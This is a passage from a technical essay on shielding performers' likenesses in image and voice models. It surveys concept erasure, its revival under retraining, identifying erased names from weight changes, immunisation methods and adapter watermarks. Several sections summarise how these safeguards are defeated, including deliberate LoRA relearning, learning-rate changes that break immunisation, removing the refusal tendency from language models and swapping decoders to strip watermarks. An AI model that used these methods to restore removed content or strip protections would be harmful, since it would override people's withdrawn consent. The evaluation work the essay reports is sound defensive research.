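George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Unlearning* that erased concepts can return when a model is trained further, even if nobody is trying to restore them and the new data doesn't include them. A studio that erases an actor from a model and then trains it on a new cast could therefore bring back her likeness by accident.

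Suriyakumar and colleagues ran the most useful experiment on people. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of seven methods, then trained the result on randomly chosen other celebrities. A face recogniser checked how often a portrait prompt still produced the erased person:

| Method | What it changes | Recognised after erasure | Recognised after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
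| ESD | Trains the model away from the name | 14% | 95% |
| SDD | Trains the model to ignore the name | 56% | 97% |
| SalUn | Trains only the most influential weights | 36% | 94% |
| SHS | Trains only the most influential weights | 8% | 89% |
| EraseDiff | Trains on erasing and preserving as linked problems | 0% | 69% |
| MACE | Solves for attention weights, then trains | 4% | 39% |
| UCE | Solves for attention weights | 0.1% | 0.4% |

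For ESD, the April update undid the March erasure almost completely. UCE barely moved.

The supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* reports similar results for three people. George and colleagues trained each erased model on ten other concepts in turn, with 50 generated images for each. A classifier recognised Brad Pitt in 68% of images from the original model, 3% after erasure with ESD, and 54% after the further training. The rate rose from 8% after erasure to 55% after further training for Lionel Messi, and from 8% to 52% for Angelina Jolie. With UCE, it rose from 4% to 24% for Pitt and from 24% to 36% for Messi, and hardly changed for Jolie.

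George and colleagues count a concept as revived only if both the classifier and CLIP scores pass a threshold, and by that rule neither UCE nor MACE revived any of the three. The rule is too lenient for enforcing limits on the use of a person's likeness. Under another method, SA, the share of pictures showing Jolie's face rose from 34% to 61%, but this still counted as "no revival" because the CLIP score fell slightly short.

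Training a model on other people can partly restore a person who was erased from it. Suriyakumar and colleagues show in a simplified linear model that some revival is inevitable whenever the training updates overlap with what the erasure removed. The UCE formula shows how such an overlap could arise. Suppose we erase $e$ from a single layer with an empty preserve list, and another performer $n$ has a text vector with cosine similarity $c$ to $e$. The erasure shifts the layer's response to $n$ by $c$ times the shift for $e$. Training on pictures of $n$ reverses that shift with an update along $n$, which also affects $e$ in proportion to $c$. This restores a fraction $c^2$ of the erased response, or a quarter if $c = 0.5$. If the erasure had not changed the response to $n$, training on $n$ would have had no shift to reverse and would not have restored any of the response to $e$.

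On this account, sparing the neighbours and resisting accidental revival are the same task, which fits UCE's good face score and its stability in the celebrity test. Real models have many layers, so this explanation is only partial. According to Aladawi and colleagues, another reason is that ESD-U changes the same weights that ordinary training updates, so ordinary training can easily change them back. The effect also occurs in image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found that accuracy on supposedly forgotten examples could rise from about 50% to nearly 100% after training on retained data alone.

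Suriyakumar and colleagues also noticed that a retrained model sometimes produced an erased object when the prompt asked for a different one, such as a car instead of an aeroplane. UCE also had this fault in at least one test. The researchers measured it only for objects. If it also happens with people, a studio that asked for one performer and got another who had withdrawn her consent would be in breach without having typed her name.

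### Projected Gradient Unlearning

Aladawi and colleagues try to harden a model after erasure by adapting Projected Gradient Unlearning. Their procedure starts with a few concepts that look like the erased one. It runs prompts for these concepts through the model, records the inputs $r$ to each layer and forms the matrix $C = \sum r^{\top} r$. The leading eigenvectors of $C$ are the directions along which these inputs are largest. They form the columns of a matrix $M$, which gives the projection $P = MM^{\top}$. The model then trains for 100 more steps, with each gradient $g$ replaced by $g - gP$ so that the updates avoid those directions. The procedure takes about six minutes.

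Tests of hardening covered Van Gogh's style and golf balls. The hardened models were then trained on ten other concepts in sequence. In a model erased with ESD-U but not hardened, the Van Gogh style returned, and the classifier recognised it in up to 71.4% of pictures. Hardening cut that peak to 28.6%, just under the 30% threshold that Aladawi and colleagues use for revival. Golf balls returned after the first concept without hardening and after the fourth with it. For golf balls erased with ESD-X, hardening made no difference.

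Using ping-pong balls, pearls and eggs as lookalikes protected the golf-ball erasure better than using tennis balls and basketballs. This suggests that the lookalikes for an actor should be people with similar faces rather than people in similar films, though nobody has tried it.

The projection can't guarantee that the erasure will survive later training, although Aladawi and colleagues say it does. It constrains the publisher's own 100 steps, and whoever trains the model next will use ordinary gradients. Any protection has to come from the weights those 100 steps produce, and the golf-ball results show that this protection is partial.

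In Aladawi and colleagues' baseline tests, before any retraining, UCE left golf balls in 80% of pictures and Van Gogh's style in 11%. George and colleagues used the same method, base model and concepts but got 1% for golf balls and 31% for Van Gogh. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that UCE is sensitive to its settings. A contract that requires a studio to "apply UCE" would therefore guarantee very little. It would be better to require a test with a face recogniser, repeated after every update, and a fresh erasure if the actor's face has returned. The testing would take longer than the erasure, which needs only 1.4 seconds per edit.

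### Deliberate relearning

All the experiments so far involve training that isn't aimed at the erased concept. Li and colleagues instead trained models to recover it. They erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods, then froze each erased model and trained a small, rank-4 LoRA adapter to bring the style back. The training set had 2,000 Van Gogh-style pictures generated by the original model. Each adapter trained for 100 steps with one picture per step, so it saw at most 100 of them.

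Their own method, CeFlune, compares the activity of the model's components with and without the concept in the prompt and retrains only those that respond to it. Before further training, 99% of its pictures showed no Van Gogh style. That share fell to 6.5% after 50 steps and to zero after 100. ESD, UCE and two other methods, SPM and ConceptPrune, ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. Only AdvUnlearn kept most of its effect, falling from 92% to 72.5%.

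AdvUnlearn's result is less reassuring than it looks. The method retrains part of the text encoder, while Li and colleagues attached their adapters to the image network, so training the adapters probably had to compensate for the changes to the encoder instead of reversing them. Someone who has the weights could also replace the edited encoder with the public original.

These percentages are for a painting style and may not carry over to faces. A face could take more training steps to restore, because a small error is enough to make it look like someone else. But ordinary likeness adapters already teach models faces they have never seen from a modest number of photographs, so further training could probably restore an erased face too.

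CeFlune's collapse is striking because it had done best against attacks that only vary the inputs. Across six concepts, none of them a person, five such attacks restored the erased concept 24% of the time on average for CeFlune, 53% for ESD and 61% for UCE. Success depended heavily on access to the erased model's weights. Ring-A-Bell, which searches for prompts without them, succeeded 19% of the time against ESD. Li and colleagues' own attack, which uses them to adjust the random noise from which a picture starts, succeeded 94% of the time. The same erasure therefore protects considerably better when a host keeps the weights than when a publisher gives them away, and resistance to clever inputs is a poor guide to resistance to retraining.

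Defences can plausibly prevent accidental revival. The studio in the example isn't trying to bring the actor back, UCE has already held up in one large test on celebrities, and the studio can check its model and erase her again if she reappears. Deliberate relearning from her pictures is harder to prevent because it's the same operation as making a licensed adapter. If the base model has forgotten her but a licensed adapter can still teach it her face, a stranger with her photographs can train another adapter that does the same. To stop him, the publisher would have to make the model hard to adapt for any purpose, or keep the weights private and decide who may fine-tune them.

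Li and colleagues point out that easy relearning is useful when requirements change. This can benefit performers, since an actor who withdraws her consent and later signs a new contract can be added back to the model within minutes.

### Working out who was erased

Edited weights can reveal the names of the people removed from a model, which the publisher may want to keep private. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who has the edited model, the public base model it came from and a long list of words. This might be enough to identify the names because, under the UCE formula, subtracting the old matrix from the new one leaves $A^{-1}e^{\top}(a - e)W$. Every column of that matrix is a multiple of $A^{-1}e^{\top}$, which comes directly from the vector for the erased name.

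The TRACER system works without information about which erasure method the publisher used. It finds the matrices that changed and computes which input directions the changes respond to. It then scores each word on the list by how much of the change the word's vector accounts for, selects the highest-scoring word, and looks for the word that best accounts for the rest of the change. It stops when the leading candidate no longer stands out from the others, and it uses the number of words selected as its estimate of how many concepts the publisher erased. The process takes seconds and doesn't require generating any pictures.

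On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER recovered the exact set of erased objects every time for UCE, even with 20 objects. For ESD, it did so every time with one or three objects and 94% of the time with five. Comparing pictures from the two models was much less accurate. Even when given the number of erased objects (five), that approach found on average only 16% of them for ESD and 37% for UCE. TRACER also did well on artists' styles and on two video models.

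Deng and colleagues left faces out because the erasure methods they tried on people also damaged unrelated content, which made the weight changes less clear. It is therefore only an inference that TRACER would work on people, but a fairly safe one for a clean edit like UCE's. An attacker could use a list of actors' names as the vocabulary, since TRACER can handle entries of more than one word.

The leak hardly matters for a star whose departure was in the news. It could be much worse for someone who asked a publisher to remove them after strangers had made sexual images of them. That person may appear on a list of a dozen people who all had some reason to object, and anyone who wants to harass them would then know whose likeness to train back into the model. A publisher could also erase some people who hadn't complained, as decoys. TRACER would presumably list them too, but readers couldn't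 tell who had complained. However, each extra erasure degrades the model further, and the people used as decoys might object.

TRACER needs the original weights, and so does anyone who gets around an erasure by simply continuing to use the old model. A publisher avoids both problems if it erases people before it first releases a model and keeps the earlier version private. But licences usually expire, and people usually withdraw consent, after the model's release. By then other people have copies of the old version, and the new one protects the actor only from users who update.

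## Approvals, keys and models built to resist retraining

An actor's control over a likeness model depends largely on what the licensee receives. The owner keeps the most control by holding the weights and approving each project. The owner can also give the licensee a file that works only with a key, or encrypted weights that only a protected chip can read. Control is weakest when the owner hands over working weights and relies on earlier training to make them hard to adapt.

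### Approval of each project

ElevenLabs, whose software generated Darth Vader's voice in Fortnite, also runs the Iconic Marketplace, where companies can license the voices of Michael Caine, Judy Garland and other famous people. ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed* explains that a customer describes the project's format, purpose, audience and intended use, and the performer or rights holder decides whether to accept. If they accept, the two sides sign an agreement that should set the permitted uses, territories and dates. According to PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History’s Most Famous Voices*, the customer needs this approval and signed terms before generating any audio for commercial use.

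An actor's agent who reads the request can reject a campaign advertisement even if its script would also suit a game. But the rights holder approves a project, not necessarily every line, and ElevenLabs offers customers "full creative control" over the performance. A dishonest customer could get approval for a documentary and then generate a few extra sentences for a commercial. The agreement could also require the actor to approve the finished audio, which would expose the extra sentences if the customer submitted them.

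Once the customer has the recording, its use is controlled mostly by contract. ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)* require customers to follow the company's rules on prohibited uses whenever they use its output. A customer who breaks those rules may lose the account but will still have the recording.

ElevenLabs has more detailed rules for its ordinary voice library, where people share clones of their own voices for pay. Under the *Voice Library Addendum*, last updated in March 2026, a performer who withdraws a voice must wait out a notice period, for example 30 days. Customers who had already added the voice can keep generating speech until the period ends, and can use that speech indefinitely. The performer chooses the notice period and may earn more by choosing a long one, but can't shorten it later.

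Performers can also turn on "Live Moderation", which checks customers' text for prohibited categories, though ElevenLabs does not guarantee that it will block such text. If a performer turns it on later, it applies only to customers who add the voice after that, so a performer who discovers abuse may be unable to use the filter against the customers responsible. There is no obvious technical reason for this limit, since a host can normally change a filter for everyone at once, as Epic did.

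### Keys that the licensee has to know

A keyed model gives useful results only when its input contains a secret. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ModelLock*, built one for models that classify images or outline the objects in them. Their key is a short instruction to an image-editing model, such as "with oil pastel". Before training, they apply it to 95% of the pictures and leave the correct labels in place. They leave the other 5% unedited but give them wrong labels. An edited picture is

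$$x' = (1-\gamma)\,x + \gamma\, G(x, k)$$

where $x$ is the original, $G$ is the editing model, $k$ is the key and $\gamma$ sets how much of the edit to blend in. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x'), y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x), y_{\text{wrong}})\big]$$

The first term trains the model $f_\theta$ to give the right answer $y$ for edited pictures, and the second trains it to give a wrong answer for ordinary ones. An authorised user has to apply the same edit to every new picture for the model to classify it correctly.

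Across five sets of images and four pre-trained models, average accuracy was 94% without a lock. Locked models scored about 6% on ordinary pictures and 92% with the key. Unlike a password, however, this kind of key can be partly right. On photographs of pets, an attacker who didn't know the prompt recovered 63% accuracy on average by guessing at a style key. Adding a secret LoRA adapter to the editing model cut this to 6%. An attacker with ten leaked edited training pictures could use a vision model to guess the style, which recovered 68% accuracy on average, or 37% with the secret adapter.

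Gao and colleagues did not test image or speech generators, but the idea could work for them too. An adapter might draw the actor only when the prompt contains a secret phrase, and draw a stranger otherwise. This would help if somebody stole the adapter file but didn't know the phrase.

The lock would do little against a dishonest studio, because a licensee needs the phrase to do its licensed work. The studio could use the phrase to make an unlicensed trailer, pass the model file and phrase to someone else, or generate enough pictures to train a copy with no lock. Gao and colleagues argue that locked models resist this kind of copying because they give wrong answers, but they do so only for people without the key.

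### Encrypted weights in protected hardware

A stronger arrangement hides the weights and the decryption key from the licensee. Some processors can reserve a region of memory that the rest of the computer, including its operating system, cannot read. The actor's agency would send the studio an encrypted model. When the studio started the program that runs it, the processor would sign a report identifying the software in the protected region. The agency's server would check the report and send the decryption key directly to that region, the only place where the weights would become readable.

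The studio could then generate dialogue on its own machines without being able to merge the model, retrain it or give away a working copy. The approved program could also filter requests and keep a log, and it could require a new key every month so that the model stopped working soon after the licence expired. This would give the agency many of a host's powers while the studio kept its unreleased scripts in its own building.

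A dishonest studio could still ask for any line the program allowed, use the audio in an advertisement and train another model on it. With enough effort, it might also extract the weights, because it would have the processor in its possession and researchers have extracted secrets from several generations of protected processors. The method works much better for a studio with suitable servers than for a game that runs on millions of players' computers, many of which lack this protection for their graphics processors.

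### SOPHON: practising the attack during training

Somebody could still obtain working weights despite keys and protected chips. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to make weights hard to retrain for a chosen purpose, an approach often called immunisation. They can't know how an attacker will train the model, so they simulate an attacker and adjust the weights until the simulated training produces poor results.

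Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, aimed to make retraining a model for a forbidden task at least as expensive as training a new model from scratch. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A,\, \phi \sim \Phi}\, L\big(\phi(f_\theta(x))\big) + \mu\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_S}\, L\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $D_A$ is data for the forbidden task, $D_S$ is data for the permitted one, and $\phi$ is a training strategy drawn from a set $\Phi$ of strategies that an attacker might use. The first term rewards a high error after the attacker's training, and the second keeps the error on the permitted task low. The constant $\mu$ balances them. The procedure repeats four steps 800 times:

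1. Copy the current weights and choose a learning rate and batch size for the simulated attacker.
2. Train the copy on forbidden data for 50 rounds, and test it on other forbidden data after each round.
3. Adjust the original weights in a direction that should make the copy perform worse.
4. Train the original weights on permitted data to repair any damage.

An exact version of the third step would trace how each original weight affected all 50 rounds. That would take a lot of compute, so SOPHON uses an approximation that ignores second-order effects.

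Maximising the error directly also makes training unstable, because the gradient grows with the error. For image generators, Deng and colleagues instead minimise the size of the noise that the model predicts in forbidden pictures. The gradient then shrinks as the prediction approaches zero, and the model cannot remove noise that it does not predict.

They tested this on faces, using an image model trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures of animals, vehicles and other things. The forbidden data was about 200,000 celebrity photographs, and the defender and the attacker each had half of the training photographs. One pass through the attacker's data brought the unprotected model's error on faces down to 0.457. The protected model's error was still 0.705 after 20 passes, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. Protection raised the error on the original task only slightly,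 from 0.478 to 0.500.

That is a strong result for a model that should never learn to draw faces, but it doesn't help much if a cast member withdraws and a film studio needs a model that can draw every face except theirs. The error on faces was also still falling at the end of the test, from 0.750 after 15 passes to 0.705 after 20.

Longer training did break the protection in image classifiers. After 20 passes with the default settings, a protected classifier scored 15% on a forbidden task with ten categories, where guessing would score 10% and the unprotected model reached 85%. But accuracy was still rising under three other optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes), so Deng and colleagues trained for another 30 passes. Two of the three then reached 76% and 79%, slightly better than training from scratch. One of these was Adam, which SOPHON's simulated attacker had also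 used, although the simulated attacks lasted only 50 rounds while the real ones lasted thousands.

Deng and colleagues point out that the successful attacks took about ten times as many passes as training from scratch. The extra training would matter for a large image model, but perhaps not for a voice or face model that someone can train overnight. They ran only preliminary tests with LoRA, and only on a classifier.

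### IMMA: making one subject hard to learn

Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, worked directly with the tools that people use to make likeness models. These include LoRA, textual inversion and DreamBooth, which trains the image model itself on a few photographs of a subject. The method solves two problems, one inside the other:

$$\max_{\theta} \; L(x_I, c;\, \theta, \phi^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^* = \arg\min_\phi L(x_A, c;\, \theta, \phi)$$

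The subject to protect is $c$, and $x_A$ and $x_I$ are separate samples of its pictures. The attacker trains $\phi$, which might be an adapter or a new word, to reproduce the subject. The defender then changes the released weights $\theta$ so that even the attacker's best $\phi$ gives a large error.

Finding that best $\phi$ in every round would take too long, so IMMA gives the simulated attacker only one training step per round. It then measures the attacker's error on the second sample and changes the model's cross-attention layers to increase that error. The attacker continues from its previous $\phi$ in the next round, so it becomes more capable as the defence improves. Protecting one subject against LoRA took 1,000 steps, or six minutes on one graphics processor.

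Zheng and Yeh first tried this on models from which ESD had erased an object, such as a parachute or a church. After brief LoRA training on 20 pictures, a classifier recognised the erased object in 45.5% of images, up from 1.3%. With IMMA, the same training raised that share to only 2.2%. But IMMA also cut recognition of the other nine objects in the test from 70.6% to 49.3%. If something similar happened with faces, removing one performer could spoil the model's pictures of the rest of the cast.

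A test on nudity is closer to the exclusions in an actor's licence. After a model with nudity erased was retrained on sexual images, a detector found 60% less nudity in its pictures than in the original model's, or 80% less when the model was protected with IMMA. IMMA therefore halved the amount of nudity that returned, which is useful but well short of enforcing a ban.

For new subjects, Zheng and Yeh used four to six photographs of objects such as a purse or a motorbike. They measured how much IMMA reduced the similarity between the generated pictures and the real object. With DINO, one of their two image-comparison models, the average reduction was 37% for textual inversion, 28% for DreamBooth with LoRA and 12% for ordinary DreamBooth. They also tried to stop a model from learning particular people's faces. This appears to have worked in their example pictures, but they give no face-recognition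 scores.

Immunisation affects both licensed and unlicensed training. A studio making the actor's authorised adapter would probably need an untreated copy of the base model, and that copy could leak.

### Retests with a less cooperative attacker

The main weakness of both methods is that the real attacker may not train the way the defender simulated. GIFT, a successor to IMMA, tries to avoid this. *GIFT* (2025) reports that IMMA needs a separate immunisation for each training method, while GIFT's does not depend on the method. The paper shows one adapter failing to relearn an erased concept, but an attacker can also vary the many settings within a training method.

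Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, changed those settings one at a time. They worked with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and five artists' styles, and tested IMMA alongside CLAMP, a newer method designed to withstand thousands of training steps. Their score is the percentage by which immunisation reduces the similarity between the retrained model's pictures and the artist's work. Zero means no protection. Averaged over the five artists, the results were:

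| What the attacker changed | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Used different pictures in the same style | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Reworded the training prompt | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| Rescaled weights without changing the model's output | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| Raised the learning rate tenfold | 3.5 | 9.2 |

These changes require little skill, and people who train adapters routinely adjust the learning rate. A third method, MIMA, protects several artists at once. Its average score fell from 20.8 to −5.3 when the learning rate rose tenfold, so the immunised model learned the styles better than an untreated one.

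Trying to anticipate such changes did not help the defender much. Li and colleagues immunised a model against five training prompts instead of one, but a differently worded prompt still cut the average score from 18.8 to 8.8. Simulating the attacker's higher learning rate didn't restore the protection either.

A likely reason is that immunisation changes where training starts but doesn't remove the weights that would produce the forbidden picture. The defender blocks only the routes to those weights that the simulated attacker tries, by making them difficult. A real attacker who uses larger training steps or different pictures can take another route.

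Li and colleagues did not test faces or SOPHON, so their exact numbers may not apply to an actor's likeness. But IMMA's score of 20 without any evasion is not very reassuring, and nobody knows whether a face would still be recognisable after that reduction.

### Evidence from language models

Researchers have studied retraining most thoroughly in language models, where the usual worry is that someone will make a model answer dangerous requests. Much like SOPHON, TAR (tamper-resistant safeguards) includes simulated attackers in the training process. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reports tests on biological questions against 26 attackers, each of which retrained the model for 500 steps by default. TAR resisted many of them but was less reliable against methods that train only a few parameters, such as LoRA, and against some learning rates not used in its own training.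 The IMMA retests also found the problem with unfamiliar learning rates.

According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Qi and colleagues soon re-examined TAR and a similar method critically. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues ran a much broader test in *TamperBench* (2026). They subjected 21 language models to nine attacks and tried up to 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, since an attacker has little use for a model that complies with every request but has lost its knowledge.

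Answers to harmful requests were scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific, convincing help. At least one attack pushed every model above 0.74. TAR lowered the highest score from 0.88 to about 0.76, but even before any attack, the protected model scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected one. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, it helped slightly with one and not at all with the other two.

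The defences did better against weaker attacks. When the attack used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, a method called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 after Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings. Methods like this might be useful against accidents, such as a studio bringing back an erased performer while training on a new cast. Against full-strength attacks, models with the same tuned defences still scored 0.82 or more.

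Part of the disagreement about these methods comes from who runs the tests. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best methods resist several hundred. An actor whose agency is considering an immunised model should ask for results from an outside tester who tried to break it.

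Some attacks need no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) covers two. One edits the model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse, and the other supplies the beginning of the answer so that the model continues it. Both work because the protected models still contain the harmful knowledge they acquired during their original training.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes keeping that knowledge out of the model by filtering dangerous material from its training data. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject instead of restoring an ability it already has. This looks like a better basis for tamper resistance than training a model to refuse, although TamperBench's experiments did not cover it.

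### Why a likeness is harder to withhold

A publisher could likewise delete every picture of the actor before training an image model. But, as with erasure after training, a stranger with photographs of her could still teach the model her face. *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026), a study of ways to protect people's photographs, describes an attacker who does this with DreamBooth and a few public pictures.

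Filtering works best if the missing knowledge is extensive and hard to replace. To restore a model's knowledge of a specialised area of biology, an attacker may have to find many technical documents, train the model on them for a long time and then work out whether its answers are correct. Restoring one actor's face takes much less information, because the model can already generate faces. The attacker can also check the result by looking at it.

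A publisher could also remove the model's general knowledge of faces, but the model would then be useless for the actor's colleagues. An image model for films needs that knowledge, and once it has it, it needs almost nothing else to reproduce one more face. The same is true of speech models that can imitate anyone from a short clip. A biology filter, by contrast, can leave out a narrow subject that most users never need.

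Each new film or game also gives strangers more recordings of the actor, however well the studio protects its own model. Similarly, PYMNTS points out that the Iconic Marketplace's approvals protect the people who join from misuse within the marketplace but don't stop anyone from cloning a voice elsewhere.

An actor can still withhold material she has never made public. A studio may have hours of recordings in which she whispers, shouts and repeats the same line in ten moods, or detailed scans of her body in motion. A model trained on these could produce a much better performance than a clone made from interviews. Keeping both the model and the recordings on a server protects something a stranger can't easily replace.

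## LoRA-Key and the tracing of leaked adapters by watermark

If an actor's agency gives out working weights, it may still be able to find out later whose copy produced a particular picture. It can build the adapter to put a watermark, a hidden message that only the agency's software can read, in every picture. If the game studio's copy and an advertiser's copy use different messages, a picture found online may be traceable to one of them. The watermark doesn't prevent misuse, but a licensee who expects to be identified has a reason to be careful.

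### Why the mark has to travel with the adapter

Suppose a developer marks the base model by adding a correction $K$ to its weights $W_0$. With the actor's adapter on top, the weights are $W_0 + K + \alpha BA$, and the pictures carry the mark. But the adapter file contains only $BA$, so anyone who has it can add it to a clean copy of the base model. The weights are then $W_0 + \alpha BA$, and the pictures carry no mark.

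Some watermarks are even easier to remove. Stable Diffusion first produces a compressed picture, called a latent, and a separate decoder then expands it into pixels. Several older methods put the watermark in that decoder. In *AquaLoRA*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) replaced the decoder with four alternatives and found that the pictures barely changed, so an attacker can remove the watermark by swapping the decoder, with almost no loss of image quality.

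Feng and colleagues therefore put their mark in the denoising network, where a customised model also stores its new faces and styles. They train a LoRA adapter that produces the mark and merge it into the model's weights. A diagonal matrix between the adapter's two factors sets the message:

$$K_m = B\,\mathrm{diag}\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{48}} \sum_{i=1}^{48} m_i v_i\Big) A$$

Each bit $m_i$ switches a learned vector $v_i$ off (0) or on (1), so the owner can give every licensee a different 48-bit message without retraining. In tests on 25 customised models from Civitai, four of them named after real public figures, the watermark reader recovered 94.8% of the bits on average.

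This works for a complete model with the actor built in. If her likeness is in a separate adapter, the mark is still in the base model, not the adapter. *AuthenLoRA* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) solves this by training the adapter to learn the likeness and the mark together. Here too, the message can be changed afterwards. But the adapter must be large enough to hold the mark. At rank 64 the adapter was 83 MB and the reader recovered 95% of the bits, while at rank 32 it recovered 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each new adapter also needs its own training run to add the mark.

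### How LoRA-Key builds a reusable mark

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Key*, train the mark once, as a separate adapter, and add it to any number of finished ones. They begin by training an encoder $E$ and a private reader. The encoder turns a 48-bit message $m$ into a faint pattern and adds it to a picture's latent $z$:

$$z_m = z + E(m)$$

The decoder expands $z_m$ into an image, which the training software damages with compression, noise and cropping. The reader is trained to recover the message from the damaged image, while other terms in the loss keep the marked image close to the original.

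Next, they train the watermark adapter, using the same objective as AquaLoRA. The frozen base model sees the plain latent with noise added and predicts the noise. A second copy, with the watermark adapter attached, sees the marked latent with the same noise and has to make the same prediction:

$$L_{\text{mark}} = \lVert \epsilon_{\theta + K}(z_{m,t}, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert_2^2$$

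The second copy learns not to count the pattern as noise, so it leaves the pattern in the picture. After training, the adapter produces the pattern without the encoder.

Training for the mark alone could distort what the picture shows. Wang and colleagues therefore compute a second gradient, $g_c$, from a loss that compares the picture's content with the original's. They subtract from the mark's gradient $g_m$ the part that lies along $g_c$:

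$$g' = g_m - \frac{g_m \cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c \rVert^2}\, g_c$$

If $g_m = (3, 4)$ and $g_c = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. A small step along $g'$ still strengthens the mark but leaves the content loss unchanged, to a first approximation. (The formula removes the shared part even when it would have helped both goals.)

To protect a likeness adapter $D$, the owner adds $K$ to it, so the deployed model has weights $W_0 + \alpha D + \gamma K$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the mark. Since $K$ was trained without $D$, only experiments can show whether the mark alters the actor's face. Wang and colleagues report a small loss of general image quality but give no face-recognition scores.

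Marking ten adapters took 5.1 hours with LoRA-Key, almost all of it for training the mark, compared with 154 hours with AuthenLoRA. However, LoRA-Key's message identifies the adapter's creator. An agency that wants to know which licensee leaked a file would have to train a separate mark for each licensee, at nearly five hours per mark. With AquaLoRA or AuthenLoRA, it could issue a new message immediately.

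### Results against edits and changed weights

The table shows the share of bits that each method's reader recovered in its developers' own tests. The tests used different sets of edits, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Test | AquaLoRA | AuthenLoRA | LoRA-Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| Image edits, on average | 92% | 95% | 98% |
| Redrawing the image with Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 87% | 86% | No result |
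| Merging with other adapters | 93–94% (one adapter) | Above 90% (five) | 94% (five) |
| Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero | No result | 95% with 70% of weights removed | No result |
| Retraining the marked weights | Mark lost, style damaged | No result | No result |

Ordinary handling of a picture doesn't erase these watermarks, but redrawing it is more of a problem. Redrawing cut AuthenLoRA's detection rate to 78%, and it requires only an ordinary image tool. LoRA-Key also worked on adapters made by strangers, including a realistic portrait adapter, from which the watermark reader recovered 97% of the bits.

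Wang and colleagues list pruning and retraining among the threats but report no pruning result. They tested "fine-tuned models" by moving the marked adapter onto three existing variants of Stable Diffusion, without retraining the adapter itself. The watermark reader recovered 91% to 94% of the bits, a useful result because people swap base models.

Feng and colleagues tested a retraining attack by further training a watermarked cartoon-style model on a public collection of photographs. The watermark disappeared, but the style also faded. They find this reassuring because an attacker would want to keep the style and usually lacks the private pictures needed to restore it. An actor can't count on the same protection, because an attacker could retrain a model of her face on her public photographs and might well wear away the watermark while keeping her likeness.

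The newer papers also report lower scores for earlier methods than the original papers did. AquaLoRA's score fell from 96% to 94% in Shi and colleagues' tests and to 86% in Wang and colleagues'. AuthenLoRA's fell from 99% to 94%. LoRA-Key's scores may well fall too when other researchers measure them.

### The chance of accusing the wrong licensee

The reader always returns 48 bits, even from a holiday photograph. The agency therefore has to decide how many must match a registered message before it accuses anyone. Wang and colleagues treat each bit read from an unmarked image as a fair coin toss, so the chance of at least $k$ matches is

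$$P(M \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{48} \binom{48}{i} \frac{1}{2^{48}}$$

For $k = 40$, this is 465,174,935 divided by $2^{48}$, or 1.65 in a million. Requiring 41 matches lowers it to 0.31 in a million, below the one-in-a-million limit that all three papers use.

That is good enough for checking one picture against one suspect, but an agency might search the web instead. Across a million unmarked pictures, the 40-bit rule would produce 1.65 false matches with a single licensee on average, and the chance of at least one would be 81%. If the agency compares each picture with the messages of 1,000 licensees, there are a billion comparisons. A stricter rule reduces the false matches but misses more of the real ones:

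| Matching bits required | Expected false matches in a billion comparisons | Marked pictures recognised after merging with five adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,653 | 99.9% |
| 41 | 312 | 99.5% |
| 43 | 7 | 95% |
| 46 | 0.004 | 50% |

The last column uses LoRA-Key's 94.4% bit accuracy after merging and assumes that bit errors are independent. Real errors probably cluster in difficult pictures. An agency can avoid much of the trade-off by collecting several pictures from the same source. The chance that two unrelated pictures both pass the 40-bit test for the same named licensee is about 2.7 in a trillion, again assuming independence.

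The coin-toss assumption can fail badly. Shi and colleagues trained their reader to return all zeros from unmarked images. A licensee whose message contained eight ones and forty zeros would match almost every unmarked picture under the 40-bit rule. The agency can avoid issuing such messages, but it should also measure false matches on a large set of real photographs, including many of the actor.

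Shorter marks are much more likely to implicate a customer falsely. Feng, He and colleagues (2023), in *Catch You Everything Everywhere*, mark textual inversions, which have room for only about eight bits per word. A platform gives each customer a differently marked version and records who received which, so it can later hold each customer to its terms of use. With 255 versions in circulation, eight random bits would match some customer's mark 255 times out of 256. Training the watermark reader to return zeros from unmarked images cut the false matches to 2.83%. At that rate, a search of 10,000 unrelated images would still implicate a customer about 283 times.

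### If the attacker learns the secret

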